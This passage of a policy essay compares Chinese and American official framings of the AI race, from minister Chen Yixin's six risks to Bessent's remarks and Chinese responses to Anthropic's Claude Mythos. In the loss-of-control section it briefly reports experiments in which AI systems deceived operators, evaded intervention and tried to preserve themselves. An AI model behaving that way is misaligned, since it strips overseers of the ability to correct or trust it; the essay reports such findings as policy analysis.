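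The demands do conflict over openness. Chen objects to closed-source systems and presents China as the open alternative. Martin notes that Chinese laboratories have become major supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that analysts see this partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence standards. But people can also use a capable model to look for flaws in software, and the developer cannot take it back once they have downloaded it. As Chinese open models improve, they too will make the attacks that Chen fears easier to carry out. Beijing can restrict what chatbots tell users in China, but it has little control over models run abroad.

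Wider use of AI creates another conflict. The government's "AI Plus" program aims to spread AI through industry, schools, hospitals and public administration, including law enforcement, as Cowhig explains. But according to Chen, the law has not settled who is responsible for automated decisions, and every new one in those places raises that question. Pooling data has a similar drawback. It gives developers more to train on but also creates a richer target for foreign spies, though money and good engineering could reduce that danger.

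Chen's two demands, faster AI development and closer oversight, are compatible in principle but compete for time and staff. Chen says AI moves faster than the law. A government could respond by slowing AI down or by writing laws faster, and he asks only for faster lawmaking. He wants reviews and monitoring to keep pace with an industry he is also trying to accelerate. That could work if the state spends heavily on them. If it does not, officials under pressure to catch up with the United States will probably cut reviews short rather than delay an important model.

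### Loss of control, and the question of slowing down

Chen does not include loss of control among his six risks. He comes closest when he writes about fully automated cyberattacks, opaque algorithms, and agents that an outsider can hijack, but in each case people misuse the system or the law fails to assign responsibility. He never considers an AI system that resists correction by its own operators. Infobae and World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* both contrast his article with American warnings about AI escaping human control, and neither reports that he raises the subject elsewhere in the article.

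Other Chinese officials and scholars also raised loss of control that summer. In the July speech, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, and that measures against loss of control must improve in good time. In August, Xue Lan and Chen Ying wrote in *People's Daily* about systems whose goals depart from human intentions and which people cannot stop. They mentioned experiments in which AI systems deceived their operators, evaded intervention and tried to preserve themselves. They wrote that such behavior had so far appeared mainly in simulated tests but deserved attention. One day after the minister's article, the CAC itself issued a new version of its AI governance framework, which identifies loss of control as a core risk, as Martin reports.

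As with the ministry's earlier warnings, the omission is weak evidence about China as a whole. It is odd here, though, because Chen quotes Xi at length, and Xi had made a remark about human control that Chen could easily have turned into a seventh risk.

Chen also does not ask Chinese companies to slow down, pause, or hold back a model. Bloomberg notes that he did not mention the American calls for slower development. He had probably finished the article before the latest of them appeared, so the omission is not a rejection. His reasoning would still make him hard to persuade. Two of his six risks, technological monopoly and algorithmic warfare, come from being behind, and a slowdown that preserved the American lead would leave China exposed to both. Amodei's essay would have done little to reassure him, because it also supported chip restrictions that would widen that lead.

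### Gao's and Chan's readings

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the article as a red line drawn before the talks with the United States. He told the New York Times that Beijing sees AI safety in adversarial terms, not as a shared humanitarian mission. In his view, Chen was telling Chinese companies and foreign rivals that China would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement (remarks carried in Infobae and Digi24).

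Much of the text supports Gao. Chen attributes five of the six risks at least partly to foreigners, and even his passage on cooperation attacks hegemonism. The Foreign Ministry's behavior that week also supports Gao. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "threat narratives" about Chinese AI would make it harder for countries to regulate the technology together, when Chen had just published such a narrative about American AI. Both men placed the danger on the other side, much as Amodei had from the American side.

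But Gao infers the whole government's position from one minister's article, and other evidence points the other way. Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. In its introduction to a collection of essays in June, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy urged the two countries to work together on AI development and governance. One of the essays considers possible cooperation against AI disinformation, which Chen describes as an enemy's weapon. Xue and Chen Ying wrote in the Party's newspaper that no country can deal with the risks alone. Neither these writers nor the Ministry of State Security negotiates for China, and Xi's words about human control carry more authority than any of theirs. The date when the minister probably wrote his article also weakens the idea of a red line for the September talks in particular.

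Some of Gao's reading still holds. Governments that distrust each other can cooperate where an accident would hurt both, and later that month China and the United States agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. The agreement is evidence against the view that rivalry rules out cooperation, but it does not refute the claim about trade-offs, because a warning line requires neither side to give up control of its data or its political system. Gao would be wrong about trade-offs if China accepted foreign inspection of its models or loosened its political controls in return for an agreement. China has done neither, and there is little sign that Washington would open its own best models to Chinese inspectors.

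Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained the first risk more concretely. He told the New York Times that Chinese leaders worry, "among other things", about a deepfake of an official saying something the official never said. A fake announcement by Xi could cause chaos if people believed it, because his words can move markets and redirect the whole bureaucracy. This concern is consistent with the ministry's earlier warning that rumors are most dangerous in the first hours of a crisis.

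Chen, though, stresses quantity. He writes of rumors made cheaply and in bulk and of armies of automated accounts, and does not mention a forged leader. Cowhig stays closer to Chen's words by taking the danger to be mass-produced comments that are varied, persuasive and apparently human. The two fears call for different defenses. Against a forged speech by Xi, the state would need a quick way to prove which recordings are genuine, and it already has censors who can delete copies and state media that can deny the speech. A flood of comments is harder to stop because each one may look like an ordinary citizen's complaint. If Chinese regulators put their effort into authenticating official video, that would support Chan's choice of example, while a focus on fake accounts and angry posts would support Cowhig's reading.

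Chan also called Chen's warning much broader than earlier ones from Chinese regulators, because it was about a general shift rather than one model or flaw. According to Infobae, the earlier warnings had tended to concern specific problems, such as a security risk that the industry ministry reported in July in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Chan thinks China must now act faster and use AI itself to repair its weaknesses. Chen's proposed measures support this view, since they include both better warning systems and faster AI research. However, the state security ministry's article of November 2023 had already covered AI risks in general, so the change is less sudden than Chan suggests.

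## American race rhetoric compared with the Chinese texts

Chen Yixin called AI the main arena of global technological competition, but he did not write that one country would win, which American officials often say. Those officials agree much less about what the winner would gain and how far ahead the United States is.

### The Action Plan and the companies' submissions

The White House published its main AI policy document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. It opens with a statement from Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction compares the AI race to the space race. In a press release, the White House (2025) counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan and quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who called victory "non-negotiable".

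The US *AI Action Plan* presents the race mainly as a competition for a market. According to the government's web page on the plan, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as quoted in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* by the AI policy publication Transformer. A country can always lose this kind of lead, because foreign customers can switch suppliers.

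The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* lists "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" as its first measure. It later lists research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers), control and robustness, followed by better evaluation of models and a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. The administration clearly did not think a race ruled out safety research, but the summary gives no budgets, so it is weak evidence of safety investment.

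AI companies had sent the government their own proposals in March 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Gilad Abiri quotes both in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as examples of companies presenting regulation as an obstacle to victory. OpenAI's date presumably comes from the State Council's 2017 plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

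OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. It used the rivalry to argue for faster data center construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI would have wanted all three even if China had no AI industry, so its warning is poor evidence of what China is doing, though it could still be true.

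### Bessent's remark and the size of the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American framing most starkly on 8 September 2026, five days before Chen's article appeared on WeChat. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said at an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart News. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, and indicated that even the large American defense budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

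In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

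Bessent's September remark is a clearer securitizing move than anything in Chen's article, because he attached a request to the threat. The request seems to have been about data centers, since The Straits Times reports that the comments appeared to target Americans who object to large projects near their homes. Bessent also told Americans, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The audience had not accepted the argument. In the same week, Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) described communities trying to block data centers and politicians of both parties distancing themselves from them.

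Trump prefers to stress that the United States is winning. After the September summit with Xi, he said the country led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the UN General Assembly he said it led by "a lot" and rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*). On 29 September he said the race would have a winner and a loser, and perhaps no second place, according to the Russian news agency Prime's *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство в сфере ИИ* (2026).

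Bessent's estimate in the spring had been three to six months, according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. The lead may have grown by September, but it seems more likely that the two men were referring to different things. Test scores, the time a Chinese company takes to match an American release, and computing power could each give a different estimate of the gap. Abiri, using test scores, reports that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, but that figure dates from early 2025 and is weak evidence about late 2026. Without an agreed measure, officials can cite a short lead to argue for urgency or a long one to claim credit.

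### The case for staying ahead

The best argument for the American position comes from writers outside government. Alex Amadori and his co-authors call it the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The argument is roughly that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research, so progress will no longer depend on how many human experts a country has. The leader's systems will then improve faster than anyone else's, and the gap will widen by itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

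The leader would turn this into military power. Proponents mention cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge drone swarms, and missile defenses that could cancel out nuclear deterrence. A country with such weapons could order its rivals to shut down their AI programs, and they could neither refuse nor catch up later. If this is right, coming second in AI would be far worse than coming second in an industry like car manufacturing, where the runner-up can still sell its products. Bessent did not give his reasoning at the Breitbart event, but this argument would justify his words. It also explains why the winner's identity matters so much to Aschenbrenner, who feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent.

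Proponents also argue for a lead on safety grounds. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead gives the United States "room to maneuver", since it could use part of the lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If the two countries were level, neither could risk stopping. Bessent made a similar point about diplomacy in May 2026, saying he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

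The argument that a lead in AI would widen itself deserves to be taken seriously, more so than in 2024, because AI systems now do much of the programming at AI companies. The argument that such a lead would bring decisive military power is weaker. New weapons need factories, tests and trained crews, and a government cannot know whether it could destroy every enemy missile until it tries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and others, cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. The paper also points out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would wait quietly while the United States built a decisive weapon.

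So far, leads in AI have not lasted. According to the Austrian institute oiip, open models consistently close the gap with the best models within months. This does not rule out a runaway lead once AI automates research, but such a lead is still a prediction.

The dominance doctrine also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. A country that reached superintelligence first and then lost control of it would have won nothing. According to Rendall and his co-authors, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials who see defeat as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. Wang had paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", so the warning doesn't come only from people who dislike the race. The safety argument for a lead works only if the leader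 is willing to slow down and give up some of that lead. In the remarks where he claimed a lead of at least a year, Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Point by point

| | American texts | Chinese official texts |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Prosperity, national security and, for Bessent, the country's ability to defend itself | Party rule first, then infrastructure, secrets, industry and military strength |
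| Source of the danger | China | "Hostile forces" and unnamed countries, mainly the United States |
| Meaning of victory | Dominance, with the most powerful systems and the most users | Holding the "initiative"; no official text here defines it as another country's defeat |
| Finish line | None in the Action Plan; Trump speaks of one winner and one loser | None, though the 2017 plan sets a target for 2030 |
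| Role of the state | Clear the way for private companies and promote their exports | Party leadership, national mobilization and security reviews |
| Loss of control | Control research in the Action Plan; human judgment "in command" for Bessent in November 2026 | Absent from Chen's article; present in Xi's July 2026 speech and the CAC's framework |

The two governments differ most over what is at risk. Chen puts political deepfakes at the top of his list, as a danger to the regime. The Action Plan's summary mentions synthetic media only as a problem for the legal system. Americans also worry about political deepfakes, but the plan does not treat them as a threat to the government's survival.

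The contrast is less complete on ideology, because both governments have views on what a model should say. The Action Plan calls for frontier models to protect "American values", and Trump signed an order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on the day the plan came out. The difference in practice is still large, because the American order concerns the models that federal agencies buy, while Chinese rules apply to every public chatbot in the country and carry the threat of punishment.

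The American texts are inconsistent about whether the race ends. The word "race" implies a finish line, as a commentator at the Lowy Institute objects, but the plan describes a lead that the United States must "maintain", with no end point. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin's interviewer doubts that anyone won the electricity race. Trump's claim that there may be no second place makes sense only if AI is more like a decisive weapon than like electricity. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that whoever reaches human-level AI first gains a permanent advantage.

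The Chinese texts are vaguer, which makes them easier to defend. "Seizing the initiative" can mean anything from leading the world to not depending on American chips. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, was more definite. China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", he said, according to NDTV Profit. Gao does not speak for the government. But his statement suggests how a country could race hard without wanting to dominate anyone, simply because its rival has announced that it wants dominance, as the United States did in the first line of the Action Plan.

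The American state plays a larger role in AI, and the Chinese state a smaller one, than their rhetoric suggests. The American plan promises an economy led by private companies but gives federal agencies more than 90 tasks. The Chinese texts put the Party in charge of everything, but Beijing has not taken over its companies' computing power.

### Statements on extreme risks in 2024

The last row of the table would have looked different two years earlier. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries about the gravest dangers of advanced AI. To find Chinese statements, Wasil and Durgin first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, then used the results to find further search terms such as "existential risk" and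 "alignment". Durgin translated statements that had no English version. For the United States, they concentrated on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

People in both countries have expressed similar fears about AI. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. In Washington, Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore, and four senators warned that AI could help people make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which mentions "unintended issues of control". Scientists from both countries also asked leading developers to spend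 at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

Unlike the American texts, the Chinese standard also covered content that violates "core socialist values" and directed companies to suspend users who kept trying to obtain forbidden material. The American texts covered the new US AI Safety Institute and its plans for an international network, which China had not joined.

The statements Wasil and Durgin collected were useful evidence that people in China also worried about losing control of AI. They could not show how common the worry was, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged the danger, and they said their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. Most of the Chinese speakers were academics. On dangerous behavior by the models themselves, the main official Chinese source was a technical standard, which ranks several levels below a speech by Xi.

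Since then the subject has gained priority in Beijing, and Xi spoke about loss of control in July 2026. Washington at first gave it less attention. The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name in 2025. In September 2026 Trump blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces" who raise "things that won't happen", according to the Associated Press. Bessent sounded quite different on 10 November, when he spoke of "shared risks" and said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He still used the language of competition, so one official can use both framings, even in the same speech.

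Chinese warnings about losing control of advanced AI also matter more now, because a Chinese company might build such a system. In 2024, Wasil and Durgin wrote that most Chinese language models lagged quite a bit behind American ones. By September 2026, The Straits Times described Chinese open-weight models as nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument and the Chinese evidence

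Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, thinks the superintelligence race is largely an American story. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In The Wire China, he calls the idea that both countries are racing to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". The claim he disputes has three parts: that China is locked in a race, that the race is to superintelligence, and that China means to turn victory into lasting dominance.

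Transformer traces how the story of an AI race with China spread in the United States, starting with alarm at the State Council's 2017 plan. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim one official later judged to be a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Under President Biden, several officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and used this to justify denying China advanced chips. Under Trump, the same rivalry became a reason to deregulate and to sell more American technology abroad. The story is probably popular partly because it can be used to justify opposite policies.

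One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article and based it largely on their joint paper, so it does not independently support his view. The article does include evidence awkward for its publisher. It lists the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as a funder of groups that shaped the Biden policy, and discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder.

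Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The "AI Plus" program for spreading AI through the economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. In its five-year plan released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the country's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. In the United States, as Rendall and his co-authors note, a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 that the government set up a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Seven years earlier, Altman had said that China had such a project.

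The official language about rivalry, from Xi's talk of winning the initiative to Chen's "close-quarters combat", counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument less than it first seems to, because he does not deny that China is competing. The texts contain no claim that superintelligence is near, or that the first country to build it would rule the others.

Chinese spending is harder to interpret. Transformer points out that the AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is small, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. American companies still spend far more, but some of the difference comes from necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing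 safety consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. The lower spending could mean that China does not want to race or that it lacks the means, and better access to chips might reveal which.

Chinese companies' stated aims are the best evidence that it is too strong to say American actors constructed the race "almost entirely". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, and Amadori et al. count Alibaba with Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think that it needs a body that can act in the physical world. Still, some Chinese executives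 are pursuing the same technical goal as American companies, though they do not present it as a way for China to dominate other countries.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the Chinese government but only partly right about Chinese companies. His argument that the state is not leading a race relies on public documents from a secretive government, and a crash program could exist without appearing in a five-year plan. But such a program would be hard to hide completely, because Beijing would have to gather scarce chips for one or a few laboratories and its best researchers would stop publishing. Chinese officials have advised AI leaders not to travel to the United States, which is a small sign of secrecy, but there is no sign yet of a concerted effort to concentrate computing power.

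American race rhetoric appears to have made cooperation harder for the people in both countries who favor it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In 2026, American conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese AI governance officials after he appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists. This evidence is anecdotal, and the two governments still opened talks.

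### Superintelligence, economic use and military advantage

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "race" for three different contests. The race to superintelligence is mainly between American companies, with a few Chinese ones behind them. It is the only one of the three that might have a finish line, and the only one in which a few months could matter enough to tempt a developer to skip tests. It also gives the two countries their strongest reason to cooperate, because winning it would not save either of them from a general loss of control over AI.

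Both governments openly compete over the economic use of AI, the United States through the Action Plan and China through "AI Plus". Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes", such as efficiency, adoption and physical integration. The case for sacrificing safety to speed is weak in this competition, because a country that adopts AI late still benefits from it, much as late adopters of electricity did, and unreliable products lose customers.

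American companies have made that case anyway. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but gave other reasons, so it is unclear how much the warning mattered.

The race is most clearly two-sided in military AI. Chen wants China to hold the initiative in algorithmic warfare, and under the Action Plan the Pentagon is to adopt more AI. The Pentagon's requested AI budget had already grown from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Neither country needs superintelligence to compete in this way. Rendall and his co-authors worry that faster automated weapons will leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that a government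 afraid of falling behind might let AI take part in nuclear decisions. Rivals have negotiated about such dangers before while still competing and distrusting each other.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes that narrative largely to securitization, with officials and commentators treating AI as a key to both national security and ideological competition. When people conflate these contests, they can use evidence about one to justify measures that belong to another. OpenAI, for example, used the fear of authoritarian AI to ask for looser copyright rules. Bessent's claim of "no day after tomorrow" is plausible, if at all, only for superintelligence, but he seems to have made it to defend data centers, many of which will do ordinary commercial work.

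## Claude Mythos and the Chinese security response

American and Chinese officials had mostly argued about the AI race in general terms until April 2026, when both governments began to worry about a specific American model, Claude Mythos. Five months later, Chen Yixin named it as a threat to Chinese infrastructure, as Stan reported in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (2026).

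### The restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The general-purpose model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against conflating these two skills. Exploiting a flaw means writing a program that uses it, for example to take over a machine. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender can often manage with just the ability to find flaws.

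According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. The model had found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The program was meant to help them find and repair flaws before attackers obtained similar tools. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for it. In October it opened a wider program, with three levels of access, to security professionals who qualify.

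The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon confirmed that the model was unusually capable. AISI ran two simulated break-ins, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. AISI cautioned that such results do not show how a model would do against a company actively defending itself.

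The restricted release looks cautious from Washington, because Anthropic gave defenders a head start instead of selling the model to everyone, including attackers, but from Beijing it looks like a decision that leaves China exposed. All eleven launch partners are American. In its announcement, Anthropic lists China among the states that sponsor cyberattacks, mentions talks with US officials about the model's "offensive and defensive" capabilities, and argues that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a company in close contact with the US government now held a long list of unrepaired flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies also use.

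Anthropic withheld the details of most flaws until they were fixed. This is normal practice, because early publication would help attackers, but it also meant that Chinese companies could not find out which of their systems were at risk.

### First reactions in China

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials initially treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Lee does not quote an official, so it is hard to say how widespread this view was or when it changed.

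The Chinese technology press was less dismissive. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a survey of Chinese commentary from April, found few writers who openly doubted Anthropic's claims, even though Claude's nicknames in China include "anti-China AI". Writers were more suspicious of the company's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting protection money and ranking its customers by how much they paid and how well their values matched its own. More seriously, it argued that companies behind the leaders have been learning by studying and imitating the best models' answers, and will find it harder to catch up if the leaders stop offering those models to the public.

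People who work in security were more alarmed. An anonymous researcher called "Wen'an" told the outlet X.PIN that if Anthropic's technical report was true, half the people in the field "should just jump into a river". Wen'an then admitted to exaggerating and said the published flaws would not let anyone empty a user's Alipay account. Wen'an thought the main change was that attacks would need much less skill, and therefore approved of the restricted release, which let large companies check their own systems first.

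Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC objected that Chinese finance, energy, government and health care depend on the same open-source software and operating systems in which Mythos had found flaws. They said Glasswing's members would learn of those flaws early and repair them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own and stay vulnerable for longer.

The IDC analysts are right about the delay but probably overstate its effect on open-source software. Fixes to Linux are public, so a Chinese bank can install them like any other user. The three flaws Anthropic described in April already had fixes. The disadvantage is greater for software written in China, which Glasswing's members have little reason to check.

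### Zhou Hongyi and the "cyber nuclear weapon"

The best-known Chinese response came from Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology. The company, known for its antivirus software, now also sells security to businesses and government, and Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body. At a conference in Beijing on 24 June 2026, he compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China needed its own version, as Shen reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026). He called the Americans "astute" for creating Glasswing and complained that they could scan Chinese systems for flaws while the Chinese could not look at Mythos.

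Zhou called this "one-way transparency", according to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). At the same event, he presented two products as a remedy. Tulongfeng searches for flaws, and Yitianzhen automates defense. 360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them.

Zhou estimated that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in "base capability". To make up the difference, 360 combines a weaker model with expert knowledge, databases of known flaws and automated tools. Zhou claimed the result was equivalent to Mythos. He compared the American approach to training one genius hacker and his own to organizing a professional team.

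The percentage is hard to interpret because Zhou did not say what it measures. A more useful figure comes from AISI, which estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The two leading open models in the comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were both Chinese. Catching up is realistic when the gap is only a few months, but that still gives an attacker plenty of time to act.

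The defensive argument in Zhou's speech is much stronger than the one about deterrence. A country that cannot find the flaws in its own power grid is vulnerable to one that can, so China has good reason to want such a tool. On deterrence, Zhou asked, "Why has there never been a real nuclear war?" and answered that both sides had the weapons and deterred each other, according to an AI translation in The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a government can show its missiles without losing them and can usually tell who has attacked. But if a government reveals a software flaw to prove its strength, the other side can repair it, and hackers often hide where an attack came from.

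Zhou also had a commercial interest in alarming his audience because he was selling the remedy. His framing still matters because officials may fund what he proposes. According to The Straits Times, he described flaw-finding AI as a national strategic asset, useful for protecting critical infrastructure and for gaining an advantage in attack.

### Li Yan and the "exclusive AI club"

Li Yan approached the subject as a foreign policy analyst. Li directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large think tank in Beijing. CICIR presents itself as an academic institution, but foreign researchers have long identified it as part of the Ministry of State Security. Its scholars meet foreign academics and publish under their own names, so their articles are not ministry statements, though they are unlikely to contradict the ministry's line.

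In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), published in English on 4 June, Li described the restricted release as the creation of an "exclusive AI club" that shuts most countries out of the most advanced technology. Li argued that models like Mythos can penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defense, and so give their owners something close to a monopoly on digital sovereignty. Li concluded that China needed technology it controlled itself, as a matter of "fundamental national interests". The article mentions that Anthropic said it held the model back because it was dangerous to release, but Li did not consider whether this was the real reason.

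Li also called for countries to address the global risks of AI together, and wrote that China does not see itself as a strategic competitor. In the same article, Li hoped that China's model of AI governance would let the country "seize the initiative in institutional competition". In his September article, Chen Yixin also called for both self-reliance and cooperation on open terms.

### The security dilemma

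International relations scholars would call this a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbor cannot be sure the weapons are only defensive, so it arms too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up less secure than before. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

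AI that finds software flaws closely fits Jervis's second condition, because defenders can use a list of flaws to repair software and attackers can use the same list to break into it. Beijing cannot verify any promise by Anthropic that its partners use Mythos only for defense. Washington has the same problem with Tulongfeng, especially since Zhou advertised it as useful for attack and the Chinese authorities had seen at least 105 of the flaws it found.

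The first condition is less certain. Anthropic hopes that defenders will eventually benefit more than attackers, because the same models can repair old software and help people write better new software. In *The global AI threat has arrived* (2026), Angela Zhang of the University of Hong Kong's Asia Global Institute and a co-author expect attackers to benefit more, because people and organizations are slow to make repairs. Zhang is probably right for the next few years, since hospitals and factories often run old software that they are afraid to update.

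Events in 2026 mostly followed the pattern Herz described. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and in June the US government ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to a less powerful version, Fable 5. According to The Decoder, Zhou cited that order as proof that Washington wanted an "absolute monopoly" and used it to argue for a Chinese equivalent. In October the Chinese government proposed its own export controls on AI that finds or exploits flaws.

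The theory fits less well in one respect. In a pure security dilemma, states want only to be safe but misread each other. Zhou openly wanted an offensive advantage, Anthropic wanted a decisive American lead, and the two governments have for years accused each other of hacking critical infrastructure. Some of the fear on each side is therefore well founded, and better communication alone would not remove it.

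Repairs to shared software can ease the dilemma because they protect both countries. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published a ledger of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, as eWeek reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. American companies that use those projects will benefit from the repairs, as Chinese companies do from Glasswing's repairs.

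### Seeking talks

Fear of Mythos also gave both governments a reason to talk. Lee thinks that momentum toward discussing AI at the May summit in Beijing came "at least partly" from the model's release. In Lee's account, Chinese and American officials could discuss AI risk in general terms before Mythos. Afterward, Beijing worried specifically that American companies might build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecommunications and logistics exposed. Rules on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication would reduce that danger even if China never obtained the model.

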